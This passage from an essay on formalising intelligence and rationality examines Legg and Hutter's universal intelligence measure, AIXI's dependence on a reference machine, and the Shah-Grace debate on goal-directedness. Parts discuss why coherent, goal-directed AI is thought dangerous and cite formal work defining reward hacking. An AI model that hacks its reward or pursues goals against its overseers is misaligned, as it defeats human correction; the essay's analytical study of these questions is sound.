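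Shannon's concept therefore changed the subject for people interested in meaning or practical secrecy, but not for engineers who wanted to know how short a message could be. The engineers' question was definite enough to leave little choice of formula.

### Rival definitions of intelligence

Definitions of intelligence have not converged as definitions of computability did, even among people who use the same method to choose one. In 2019 the AI researcher Pei Wang applied Carnap's four criteria and defined intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while its knowledge and resources are insufficient. A system with all the time and knowledge it needs can follow a perfect procedure, which Wang does not count as intelligence. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, has unlimited computing power, so it seems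 to fall outside his definition.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, used Wang's method but reached a different result. He compared six definitions, based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation, efficient learning and prediction. He preferred the one based on prediction but thought it left out how predictions help anyone. He therefore proposed that intelligence is the ability both to predict the future accurately and to benefit from those predictions.

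Carnap's criteria exclude some definitions. As Chen notes, the time somebody takes to run 100 metres is exact and simple, but it has nothing to do with what people mean by intelligence. However, the criteria do not determine which serious candidate is best, partly because Carnap assigned them no weights. Chen also points out that people can judge fruitfulness only later, by how many scientific theories come to use the concept, and in the meantime he uses signs such as testability. Researchers choosing a definition therefore have to guess how fruitful it will be, although fruitfulness was the criterion Carnap cared about most.

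Wang and Chen also want definitions for different purposes. Wang wants one to guide research on building intelligent machines. Chen wants to compare people with AI systems, and he requires "intelligent" to mean the same in "she is more intelligent than he is" as in a comparison of two programs. He therefore avoids terms like "memory", since people can add memory to a computer but not to a person. Carnap would not have minded two good explicata for two purposes, but he gave his two concepts of probability separate names, probability₁ and probability₂. Writers on intelligence seldom do this, so a reader may think these writers disagree about one concept when they are discussing several.

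Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the "intelligence density" of a system as log N / C, without reference to goals or environments. N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce, meaning outputs that do not help predict each other, and C is the length in bits of a full description of the system. The definition separates memorising from knowing. A table of all 10,000 products of two numbers from 1 to 100 takes about 140,000 bits, at 14 bits per product. The base-2 logarithm of 10,000 is 13.3, so the table's density is about 0.0001, and a larger table's would be even lower. Choi estimates that the method children learn for long multiplication takes about 800 bits. It works for numbers of any length, and its density is about 0.8 for numbers with 100 digits and 8 for numbers with 1,000. In Choi's terms, a system "knows" a subject if its density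 grows without limit while its description stays the same length.

The four definitions give different verdicts on a chess program that plays superbly and never learns:

| Definition | What counts as intelligence | The chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward in all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more | Very low score |
| Wang | Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources | Not intelligent, because it does not adapt |
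| Chen | Predicting accurately and benefiting from it | Probably some, since it foresees its opponent's replies and profits from them |
| Choi | Many independent outputs from a short description | Knows chess |

The everyday word's vagueness about borderline cases cannot explain differences this large. Chess programs are among the first things people discuss when they ask what machine intelligence is.

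Choi thinks the most fundamental objection to his argument may be what he calls the "Redefinition Objection", that he has redefined intelligence rather than shown that machines have it. He replies that this assumes there is a real intelligence which his definition misses, though there is no agreed definition of it. If intelligence is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not people have a word for it, he believes his formula measures it. If it is not, the formula still measures a real quantity that helps to explain things.

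The first half of this answer assumes what Choi needs to show. Intelligence could be a natural kind that some other formula measures. The lack of an agreed definition does not help him either, since people can recognise without one that a sprint time is not intelligence. The second half is better, and close to Carnap's reply to Strawson, but it makes the case for the definition depend on its results. Choi suggests comparing the densities of various systems with people's judgements of how intelligent those systems are, but leaves this to future work. He also concedes that a source of truly random outputs technically meets his criterion for knowing, so he needs a separate requirement that the outputs be correct, which the formula does not contain.

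Choi's treatment of John Searle's argument about understanding Chinese clearly illustrates Strawson's worry. Searle claimed that arranging symbols by rules is not enough for meaning. In any area where there are correct answers, Choi identifies meaning with choosing and ordering operations so that the answers come out right, and he concludes that Searle's claim is false there. Someone who agrees with Searle will reply that a system could give correct answers without meaning anything by them, which was Searle's point. Choi is more cautious about intentionality, the property of being about something, where he describes his account as a competing frame and not a refutation of Searle on his own terms.

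Choi sees his formula as compatible with Legg and Hutter's. He suggests that theirs measures how well a system can acquire new abilities, while his measures an ability the system already has. If so, the two formulas formalise different concepts that share a name.

### The billion-dollar counterexample

The formal version of a definition is sometimes closer to the everyday concept than the informal version. One critic of Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition objected that a billion dollars would greatly increase his ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but would not make him more intelligent. Strength, charm and powerful friends would have the same effect. The critic suggested restricting intelligence to whatever helps an agent both to choose plans that fit its values and to carry them out. He argued that money and charm mainly help with carrying plans out.

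Another reader replied that the formula already excludes money. In the formula, an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, and that rule is all it carries from one environment to the next. A bank balance is part of the environment, so it stays behind. On this reading, the counterexample rests on a confusion between being able to achieve a lot in one fixed environment, which is closer to power, and doing well across many.

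The critic was not fully satisfied, because he thought it natural to regard strength and charm as properties of a person and not of their surroundings. A human brain is as much a part of the body as the muscles are, so it seems arbitrary to assign the brain to the agent and the muscles to the environment. The other reader answered that a rule for choosing actions cannot be physically strong, though it can include social skills. He admitted that the boundary is less clear for an agent that is part of the world it acts in. The critic accepted that the definition works given the assumptions of the full mathematical account, but pointed out that Legg and Hutter had also published the sentence without those assumptions.

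The reply defends the formula well. The sentence has a consequence that almost everyone would reject, and the formula avoids it by separating the agent from the environment. But Legg and Hutter can keep money out of the measure because they treat the agent as separate from the world, which no actual person or machine is.

### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what kind of thing intelligence is. *Something like realism about rationality* credits the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo with introducing one name for it, "realism about rationality", in September 2018. Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is an object's mass times its velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. An organism's fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write down a simple equation that gives it in terms of the organism's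 more basic traits, because the equation would have to include practically the whole organism and its surroundings. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to resemble momentum, but Ngo thought it was more like fitness.

One reader replied that fitness is easy to define, for example as an organism's expected number of descendants. Ngo answered that this says how to measure fitness but not how it works. Universal intelligence likewise specifies what a high score is without explaining how a real system achieves one. AIXI does not explain this either, since it considers every possible program. Ngo said he did not count AIXI as a simple yet powerful theory of intelligence, for the same reason he did not count physics as a simple yet powerful description of biology.

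The comparison with fitness still leaves room for theory, because biologists have general theories of evolution even though they cannot calculate a particular animal's fitness. Ronald Fisher explained why many species produce about as many sons as daughters. If males are scarce, each has more offspring on average than each female does, so parents who produce more sons have more grandchildren, and males become more common until the numbers even out. His argument does not require an equation for any individual's fitness. Researchers could likewise prove useful things about intelligence without one formula that measures it. Ngo later wrote that he had changed his mind and now held a view very close to the realism he had criticised.

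*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar division among AI researchers. In the paper's terms, realists believe that a single universal process underlies all intelligence, that scientists can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims and think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a particular body and environment, with no common scale.

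Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest, where animals do better by using landmarks. A realist regards both methods as approximate solutions to the same problem of finding a good path under uncertainty. A pluralist thinks that human observers have imposed this common problem on animals that are doing different things. Oldenburg and colleagues place Legg and Hutter with the realists, because a weighted sum over environments makes sense only if success in one environment is comparable with success in another.

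For a consistent pluralist, then, Legg and Hutter changed the subject as soon as they decided that intelligence is a single number. But Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a difficulty too. If every way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that a pluralist may do better to ask about more specific properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others, but that would also change the subject, even without a formula.

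A researcher may believe that all intelligence has a common basis and still use a separate test for each ability, because no universal measure is practical yet. Evidence could partly settle the disagreement. If agents that do well in one kind of environment usually do well in the others, most reasonable weightings will rank them in much the same order, and the choice of formula will hardly matter. If success in one kind does little to predict success in another, each weighting measures something different. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, although they dispute whether a single ability explains this. The pattern need not extend to ants, octopuses and computer programs, and it did not hold for Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

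## Whether a formal claim rules anything out

Evidence can settle a dispute about a formal claim only if some possible result would count against the claim. Critics often say that nothing could count against the idea that a rational agent maximises a utility function. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. If the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility, and a rational agent takes the action with the highest total.

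Economists and AI researchers support this idea with coherence arguments, which are meant to show that agents who violate it lose out by their own standards. Suppose someone prefers cherries to apples, bananas to cherries and apples to bananas, and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one they like better. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple again, and end up where they started but three cents poorer. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a few axioms, one of which rules out circular preferences like these, chooses as if they were maximising expected utility.

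### A utility function for any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) argued that the danger comes from systems that pursue goals in the ordinary sense, and that no coherence theorem shows a maximiser of expected utility must do so. He was responding to people who reasoned that a superintelligent AI would notice any incoherence in itself before anyone else did. It would therefore look like a maximiser of expected utility, which many people think is dangerous.

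His argument defines a utility function U(h, a), where h is everything that has happened so far and a is an action. U(h, a) is 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. A robot that only twitches then gets 1 at every step, the highest possible value. The same construction works for a chess champion or a falling stone, so "it maximises a utility function" does not distinguish between them.

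The recipe needs a small change for agents that can stop. Suppose the robot's routine makes it switch itself off after 10 steps, for a total of 10. If it departed from the routine once, in a way that kept it running for 100 steps, and afterwards did whatever it would normally do in its new situation, it would get 99. A version in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem. It rewards the agent every few steps, but only if its whole history so far belongs to a chosen set, so the agent can lose all its later rewards by departing once. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses penalties instead. An action that the agent might take earns 0 and any other action earns −1, so no behaviour can score higher than the agent's own.

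Leike and colleagues showed that some reward function would make an AI system behave as its user intends. They defined the function by the set of all acceptable histories and called it a trivial example. The proof was easy because it puts no limit on how complicated the function may be. They pointed out that the proof leaves practical questions open, such as whether a program could learn the function from a reasonable amount of human feedback.

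Shah considered whether his recipe makes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem empty, and answered that most of their axioms are about gambles. If we see only a single course of events, with no probabilities, the axioms require only that preferences not be circular. We can always meet that requirement by ranking what actually happened above everything else.

With gambles, the theory does exclude some choices. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953:

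| Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. If u₅, u₁ and u₀ are the utilities of the three results, choosing A over B means that u₁ > 0.1u₅ + 0.89u₁ + 0.01u₀, which simplifies to 0.11u₁ > 0.1u₅ + 0.01u₀. Choosing D over C means, after a similar subtraction, that 0.11u₁ < 0.1u₅ + 0.01u₀. No utilities satisfy both inequalities, so people who make these choices are not maximising expected utility.

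The contradiction disappears, though, if we count getting nothing from B and getting nothing from D as different results with different utilities. Someone who picks B and gets nothing has given up a guaranteed million, which may feel worse than getting nothing from D. We can keep splitting results this way until the theory fits every choice anyone could make.

### What a consistent shopper cannot buy

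Economists usually limit what utility can depend on. In the simplest theory of the consumer, it depends only on how much of each good a shopper takes home, and a basket with more of everything is always better. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved exactly which purchases such a shopper could make.

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears, and we watch her on two trips. The last column shows what the basket from her other trip would have cost at that day's prices.

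| Trip | Apple | Pear | She buys | She pays | Cost of her other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

On the first trip, she could have bought 2 apples and 1 pear for $4 and spent the remaining dollar on a third of an apple and a third of a pear. This larger basket is better than 2 apples and 1 pear because it contains more of both fruits. She chose 1 apple and 2 pears instead, so 1 apple and 2 pears must have a higher utility than 2 apples and 1 pear. By the same reasoning, the second trip shows that 1 apple and 2 pears must have a lower utility. No utility function of the permitted kind fits both purchases.

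If we swap the purchases, a utility function does fit them. She now buys 2 apples and 1 pear on the first trip and 1 apple and 2 pears on the second. She pays $4 each time, and the other basket would have cost $5. She may have had only $4 to spend, so neither purchase shows that she prefers one basket to the other. One utility function that fits is the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears. With $4 at the first trip's prices, 2 apples and 1 pear give a utility of 2, and nothing else she can afford gives more.

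Afriat's theorem covers records of any length. Suppose we draw an arrow from each basket a shopper bought to every other basket in the record that would have cost no more at that day's prices. If some chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, and at least one of its arrows points to a basket that would have cost strictly less, then no utility function fits the record. Otherwise, some utility function fits. Afriat also proved that whenever some utility function fits, there is one for which each extra apple adds no more utility than the one before. Economists often assume this about utility, but a record of purchases can refute the assumption only by ruling out every utility function.

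Some sets of data also make it impossible for the theory to fail. If prices stay the same and the shopper spends more every year, each year's basket costs more than any earlier basket. No chain can then lead back to its start. Her purchases will fit the theory whatever she buys, so an economist learns nothing about her by finding that she behaved rationally.

Someone could still defend the shopper in the table by saying that she had guests to feed on the second trip, or that she enjoys fruit more when it is expensive. If utility may depend on the date or the price, a pear on one trip is a different good from a pear on the other, and again any purchases will fit. The equation is the same, but the list of things that utility may depend on has grown. An economist who adds to the list only after seeing a violation is protecting the theory from the evidence, but saying that the shopper had guests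 makes a new claim that somebody can check.

The equation can also rule something out when we know how an agent ranks its options, as well as how it behaves. Suppose a robot chooses between a hammer and a drill in the morning and between a saw and a brush in the afternoon, and each choice earns a separate reward. Any of its four plans can be the best, so its choice of plan rules nothing out. But if it ranks hammer and saw above drill and saw, it must also rank hammer and brush above drill and brush. Only 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four plans are possible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* lists 12 strict rankings of an agent's options in another small environment and finds that only 6 can come from a reward function. Researchers who ask whether rewards can express every goal therefore start from an agent's preferences, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) does, rather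 than from a single course of action.

### Grace's reply to Shah

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace accepted Shah's construction but argued, for two reasons, that people had concluded too much from it.

A claim can imply that some outcomes are improbable without making any impossible. Suppose someone says that a coin lands heads 90% of the time. Any sequence of tosses is compatible with this, but ten tails in a row would have a probability of one in ten billion, and anyone who saw them would give up the claim. Coherence arguments could likewise imply that some kinds of behaviour are much more likely than others, even if every kind remains possible. When we ask whether a formal claim rules anything out, we should therefore also ask whether it implies that anything is improbable.

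Her other objection was that being able to describe an agent's behaviour as coherent does not show that the agent is coherent, because that depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She imagined two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple are enjoying sitting there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

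Grace also described a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evenings only, although the ordinary membership cost $5. Shah's recipe would supply a utility function for which this sequence is ideal. But if the assistant values both money and access to the gym, and weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it is wasting something it cares about. Both the assistant and the people who built it then have a reason to change how it chooses.

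She expected such changes to make an agent more goal-directed. An agent that will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is likely to settle on a rate in between, such as twelve. It is very unlikely to come to value the exact series of trades it made. It will also pursue its goals more effectively, because its trades will no longer work against each other.

Grace's argument restores content to the claim that agents maximise utility, but it does so by adding a second source of evidence about their preferences. When behaviour is our only evidence, we can always attribute preferences that fit it. But an agent's behaviour may conflict with preferences we discover in another way, such as by studying the mechanism that produces its choices. Grace acknowledged that it isn't obvious what counts as a preference inside a machine. She called her view about where the changes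 lead a guess, and she did not know how strong the pressure would be, since people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

Neither writer refutes the other's main point. Shah's claim was about what follows from the theorems alone, and he left open the separate argument that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems. Grace agreed that an agent can be coherent without seeming goal-directed. In later exchanges, defenders of the original argument have said that training would eliminate strange preferences over whole histories, because developers grade AI systems on results and a system that trades in circles gets poor results. That may well be true, but it is an empirical premise about how people train AI systems, not part of the mathematics of expected utility.

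### The free energy principle

A similar dispute surrounds the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's mathematical account of life and mind. It starts from the observation that living things stay within a narrow range of conditions. A human body is usually at about 37 degrees and hardly ever at 30. The less probable a state is, the higher its "surprisal". A state with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. An organism that survives keeps its average surprisal low.

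Variational free energy is the surprisal of what the organism senses plus a penalty for misjudging the cause. Suppose a lizard feels heat, which it does half the time, so the surprisal is 1 bit. In its model of the world, the heat comes from the sun with probability 3/4 and from a lamp with probability 1/4. If the lizard's guess matches these probabilities, the penalty is zero and the free energy is 1 bit. If it treats the two causes as equally likely, the penalty is about 0.21 bits and the free energy is about 1.21 bits. Since the penalty is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprisal. The organism can reduce free energy by improving its guess or by acting to change what it senses. In Friston's terms, a cold lizard that moves into the sun "predicts" that it will be warm and makes the prediction come true. According to the free energy principle, anything that keeps itself distinct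 from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising free energy.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, called the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology" and noted that Friston and other supporters agree. He did not think this alone made it useless, because every proved theorem is a tautology in the same sense. Physicists often use Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from each continuous symmetry in the laws of physics. Anyone trying to prove, without mentioning the theorem, that a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum would more or less have to prove the theorem along the way. Byrnes argued that the free energy principle has no such use, because every claim he had come across about how the brain works was easier to explain without it.

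Byrnes illustrated this with a thermostat, which someone could describe as "predicting" a constant temperature and using the heater to fulfil the prediction. He then asked what happens if two thermostats control one heater. Suppose they are set to 18 and 20 degrees. If the heater runs only when both call for heat, it comes on below 18 degrees, and if either is enough, it comes on below 20. People who think of a thermostat as a switch that responds to temperature see this immediately, but Byrnes bet that people who think of it as making predictions would struggle. He also worried that calling this a prediction hides how a thermostat differs from a weather-forecasting computer, which produces a signal now that is meant to match a later one.

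Byrnes's discussion also shows how a tautology can be useful for refuting claims about what it implies. If someone says the principle implies that organisms do X, we can refute this without observing any organism, by describing a simple system that maintains itself but doesn't do X. The principle applies to that system too, so it can't imply X.

In *The math is not the territory*, the philosopher Mel Andrews (2021) also considers the principle empty but does not regard this as a fault. Andrews separates a model's structure (its equations) from its construal (what a scientist takes the equations to be about). In 1910 Alfred Lotka published equations to describe chemical reactions. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent ones to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic became more common when fishing almost stopped during the First World War. It makes no sense to ask whether the equations alone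 are true, but Volterra's claim about the fish could have been false.

On this view, the free energy principle is only a structure. Researchers have used it to model the brain, the growth of multicellular organisms and social behaviour. In some of their models the mind represents the world, and in others it does not. There are also both dualist and materialist versions. A single theory could not support all of these models without contradicting itself. Andrews therefore proposes accepting that the principle is an "empty formalism" and using its name only for the mathematics. "FEP models" add a construal to the mathematics, and scientists can compare the resulting claims with experiments.

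Andrews mentions a theorem that makes the principle resemble Shah's utility functions. Under certain assumptions, any way of making decisions that keeps some measure of loss low is optimal for an agent with suitable prior beliefs. We can therefore watch what an organism does and then attribute expectations that make its behaviour optimal. Critics have long asked why an animal that wants to avoid surprises doesn't sit in a dark room, where nothing happens. The usual answer is that animals don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so being in one would surprise them. But if an animal did stay in the dark, we could use the same theory to say that it expected darkness. To make a prediction, researchers have to specify the animal's expectations beforehand, as Afriat specified what utility could depend on.

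Some researchers have used the free energy principle in this way. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (March 2023) denied that any of Byrnes's arguments were strong. It quoted supporters who had compared the principle to Noether's theorem, and offered an experiment called DishBrain as a case that would be hard to understand without the principle. In that experiment, reported in 2022, a team connected a layer of living neurons in a dish to the video game Pong. The researchers stimulated the cells with a regular signal after a hit and an irregular one after a miss. The cells got better at the game, as they should if neurons act to make their input more predictable.

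That prediction could have failed, so this use of the principle meets Andrews's standard for a model with content. The result supports the claim that those neurons avoid unpredictable input, but gives little support to the principle itself. If the cells had not improved, its supporters could have kept the principle and attributed different expectations to the cells. The reply also conceded that an explanation without the principle should be possible. The experiment is better evidence that the principle helped researchers find something worth testing than that the principle is true.

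*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022; revised June 2025) rejects the charge that users of the free energy principle mistake their mathematics for the world. It presents the principle as a model of systems that can themselves be described as modelling their surroundings, so the term "inference" is deliberately part of the mathematical description. This answers the charge, but it does not identify an observation that would count against the principle.

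After publishing *The Idealized Mind* in 2025, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff defended a different comparison, between the free energy principle and a law of Galileo's. Galileo argued that a ball released on one side of a U-shaped track would rise to the same height on the other. Friction and air resistance stop any real ball from doing this, but the law holds in an idealised model. In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff considers the free energy principle valid in the same sense. A reader objected that Galileo only removed physical properties such as friction, while Friston adds something that physics does not contain when he says that neurons infer. Galileo's law is also testable, although it is never exactly true, because experimenters can make a track smoother and check that the ball rises closer to its starting height. Kirchhoff does not say what researchers could reduce in a brain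 to make it fit the free energy principle more closely.

The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues that the free energy principle does not explain what is special about life. Her preferred alternative, described in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, is "constraint closure". Roughly, the parts of a living thing maintain the conditions that the other parts need, as the heart supplies the lungs with blood and the lungs supply the heart with oxygen. A definition of life based on this idea would exclude a thermostat, which does not maintain its own parts, whereas the free energy principle can describe a thermostat and a lizard in the same terms. That breadth may be useful in a general modelling language, but it is a drawback when explaining what makes the lizard alive.

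### What universal intelligence rules out

Legg and Hutter's formula is a measure and makes no claim about the world, so by itself it rules out no observation. It does rule out calling every agent highly intelligent, which a looser definition might not. Shah's construction shows that for every agent, some environment rewards exactly what that agent does. If intelligence meant earning the maximum reward in at least one environment, the twitching robot would be as intelligent as any other agent.

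Legg and Hutter avoid this by fixing the set of environments, and the rule for weighting them, before evaluating any agent. Their sum still includes an environment made to suit the robot if a program can compute it, but that program has to contain a description of the twitches. If the twitches follow a patternless sequence of 1,000 bits, the environment's complexity is about 1,000 and its weight about 2^(−1000). Success there adds almost nothing to the robot's score, and the twitches are of little use in the simpler environments, which have more weight.

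Statements about an agent's score can also be shown to be false, even though nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding a 20-bit program for an environment shows that the environment's complexity is at most 20, so its weight is at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. An agent that earns 0.5 in that environment must score at least 0.0000004 overall, so any claim that it scores lower is false.

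All this depends on the reference machine. Someone who chooses the machine after seeing how two agents performed can put either one ahead, unless one did at least as well as the other in every environment. Exchanging the complexities in the toy case changed the ranking in this way. Legg and Hutter's published formula does not specify a machine, so somebody has to choose one before most comparisons between agents can turn out to be wrong.

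## Whether formalising exposes hidden assumptions

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence requires a choice of reference machine. Their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, doesn't mention one, and few people who would accept that definition have ever chosen one. Suppes would probably count this in favour of formalisation, because writing the formula reveals an assumption that the informal definition left unstated. But the formula may instead have introduced an assumption that nobody needed before. To tell which happened, we have to know what people believed beforehand, which derivation raised a problem for that belief, and whether they could have found the problem by arguing in words.

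### Simplicity depends on the reference machine

Agent P earned 0.9 in environment A and 0.2 in B, while Q earned 0.3 and 0.8. P came out ahead because A had the shorter program on the original machine, 1 bit against 3. Suppose somebody builds a new machine with two rules. If a program consists of the single digit 0, the machine runs environment B. If a program begins with 11, the machine drops those two digits and passes the rest to the old machine. B now has a 1-bit program, and A's old 1-bit program has grown to 3 bits. The agents behave exactly as before, but Q wins:

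| Agent | A (3 bits, weight 0.125) | B (1 bit, weight 0.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.1125 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.2125 |
| Q | 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.0375 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.4375 |

The invariance theorem seems as if it should prevent this. It implies that changing the machine changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by at most a constant, which is the same for all objects. This is because a program for one machine will run on another if we put a fixed-length translator in front of it. In the example, the translator is the prefix 11 and the constant is 2 bits.

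Someone who studies very long strings can ignore the constant, because even 2,000 bits hardly matter to a string with a complexity of a million. But in Legg and Hutter's formula complexity is an exponent, so 2 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 4, and 100 extra bits divide it by about 10³⁰. The constant is also proportionally largest for environments with short programs, which have most of the weight. This is why the ranking flips in the toy case even though the theorem holds.

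A program that only makes predictions can cope with a badly chosen machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that changing the machine changes the number of errors such a program makes on a computable sequence only by a constant. The program sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so it can learn from its mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if its starting assumptions discourage an action, it may never find out that they were wrong. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

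Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that makes AIXI dogmatic. For any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as "do nothing", the machine can give a high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, but never gives any reward again once the agent breaks it. They call this going to hell. An agent that obeys the rule sees exactly what it would see if there were no hell, so it never gets any evidence against the threat.

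Suppose this environment has ten times the weight of all the ordinary ones together. AIXI then expects at most 1/11 of the maximum reward, or about 0.09, from breaking the rule, so it will obey as long as it expects at least 0.1 from obeying. If the task is to predict binary digits, the rule might get only every third digit right. AIXI would then be right a third of the time, while coin tosses would be right half the time. The rigged machine need not differ much from the original. By Leike and Hutter's figures, programs written for the original would need only about 4 extra bits to run on it.

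The measure itself is even easier to rig. Once we know AIXI's first action, we can choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment that forever punishes agents that start with that action and forever rewards all others. AIXI then scores close to 0, and the others score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also showed that for every agent a program can imitate, including one that does nothing, some machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. If only a fixed number of rounds count, all agents tie on some machine. Each of that machine's programs begins with one hidden digit per round, which determines whether the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions in that round. Both values of the digit have equal weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its average score.

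### An honour that every agent shares

In 2002 Hutter published a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* reported this in 2014 as a result about AIXI in particular, but added that many agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with considerable knowledge of it, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI.

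A year later, Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that tries to fail. An agent X is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. To do better than X anywhere, a rival must act differently from X at some point. But there is an environment that leads both agents to that point, then gives a reward of 1 in every later round to an agent that acts as X does there and nothing to one that doesn't. The rival does worse than X in that environment, so X is Pareto optimal.

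Hutter proved that a variant of AIXI can eventually catch up with an agent that knew its environment from the start. But no agent can do this across all computable environments, so the theorem does not establish that AIXI is optimal either. Leike and Hutter concluded that every remaining claim that AIXI is optimal is either trivial or depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, though AIXI may still serve as a gold standard.

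An agent that explores more can overcome a bad choice of machine. Leike and Hutter mention one, designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine. It has to try actions even when they are known to be very likely to prove extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, because even the best possible performance may be poor once it is stuck there.

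Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that the choice of machine leaves some bias in their measure, so this assumption was not completely hidden. The later proofs showed how large the bias was. People could have noticed without mathematics that "simple" depends on the language used to describe things. They would have been much less likely to discover without it that Pareto optimality was worthless as a distinction, because Hutter himself had relied on it for thirteen years. Here mathematics corrected an expert's mistake, although the mistake was about AIXI and not about the everyday concept of intelligence.

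The obvious way to rescue the measure is to find a natural reference machine and use only that one. In 2010, Markus Müller proposed weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another. He looked for a set of weights that would stay the same when he repeated the procedure, but no such weights exist. Another suggestion is to allow only machines that have a short translator to and from some ordinary machine, but Leike and Hutter reply that somebody then has to choose the ordinary machine.

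### Why simple environments should count for more

Even with a natural machine, it would be unclear why simplicity should matter. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski read Legg and Hutter's weights as a claim that simple environments are more likely than complex ones, and they know of no serious foundation for it. People differ enormously in what they call simple. Simple and complex things also coexist throughout the world. Particles form both molecules and galaxies, and people form both families and nations.

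Dominitz and Manski accept that simplicity can be desirable in an algorithm, because it saves computing or helps with predictions about new data. They cite a defence of Occam's razor from machine learning theory that makes no assumption about whether the truth is simple. But having a reason to try simple hypotheses first does not show that the world is simple. They also question why a scientist has to settle on one hypothesis when several fit the data, instead of reporting what each predicts.

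Dominitz and Manski's own approach comes from decision theory and has two steps. The decision maker first discards any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse, and then chooses among the rest. There is no single best way to make that choice. In Legg and Hutter's problem, the first step is the test of Pareto optimality. Every agent passes it, so the whole ranking depends on the weights that Dominitz and Manski reject.

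Legg and Hutter could answer that their weights describe what a test of intelligence should emphasise, not which environments are common. They would then need to justify that emphasis. Their appeal to Occam's razor shows at most that intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations when they learn. Somebody could accept that and still test agents in environments of any complexity.

If a crow does better than a pigeon at some tasks and worse at others, anyone who ranks them overall has to give some tasks more importance, whether they notice it or not. The formula exposes that assumption, but Legg and Hutter added the further assumption that importance halves with each extra bit of program length. A sceptic who says that all these difficulties belong to the formula is therefore partly right, since people call a crow cleverer than a pigeon without ever thinking about all computable environments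 or a machine to run them on.

### The wall between agent and environment

The formula also assumes that the environment can affect an agent's observations and rewards but can never change the agent itself. In this model, a robot that drives into the sea loses future rewards, but its program continues to choose actions, undamaged.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed this assumption in two stages. They first put the agent's memory inside the environment, which could then overwrite it. Next they let the environment perform all of the agent's computations, so that the environment's limits of time and space also applied to the agent. They presented the result as the first formal measure of intelligence for agents that are fully part of their environment.

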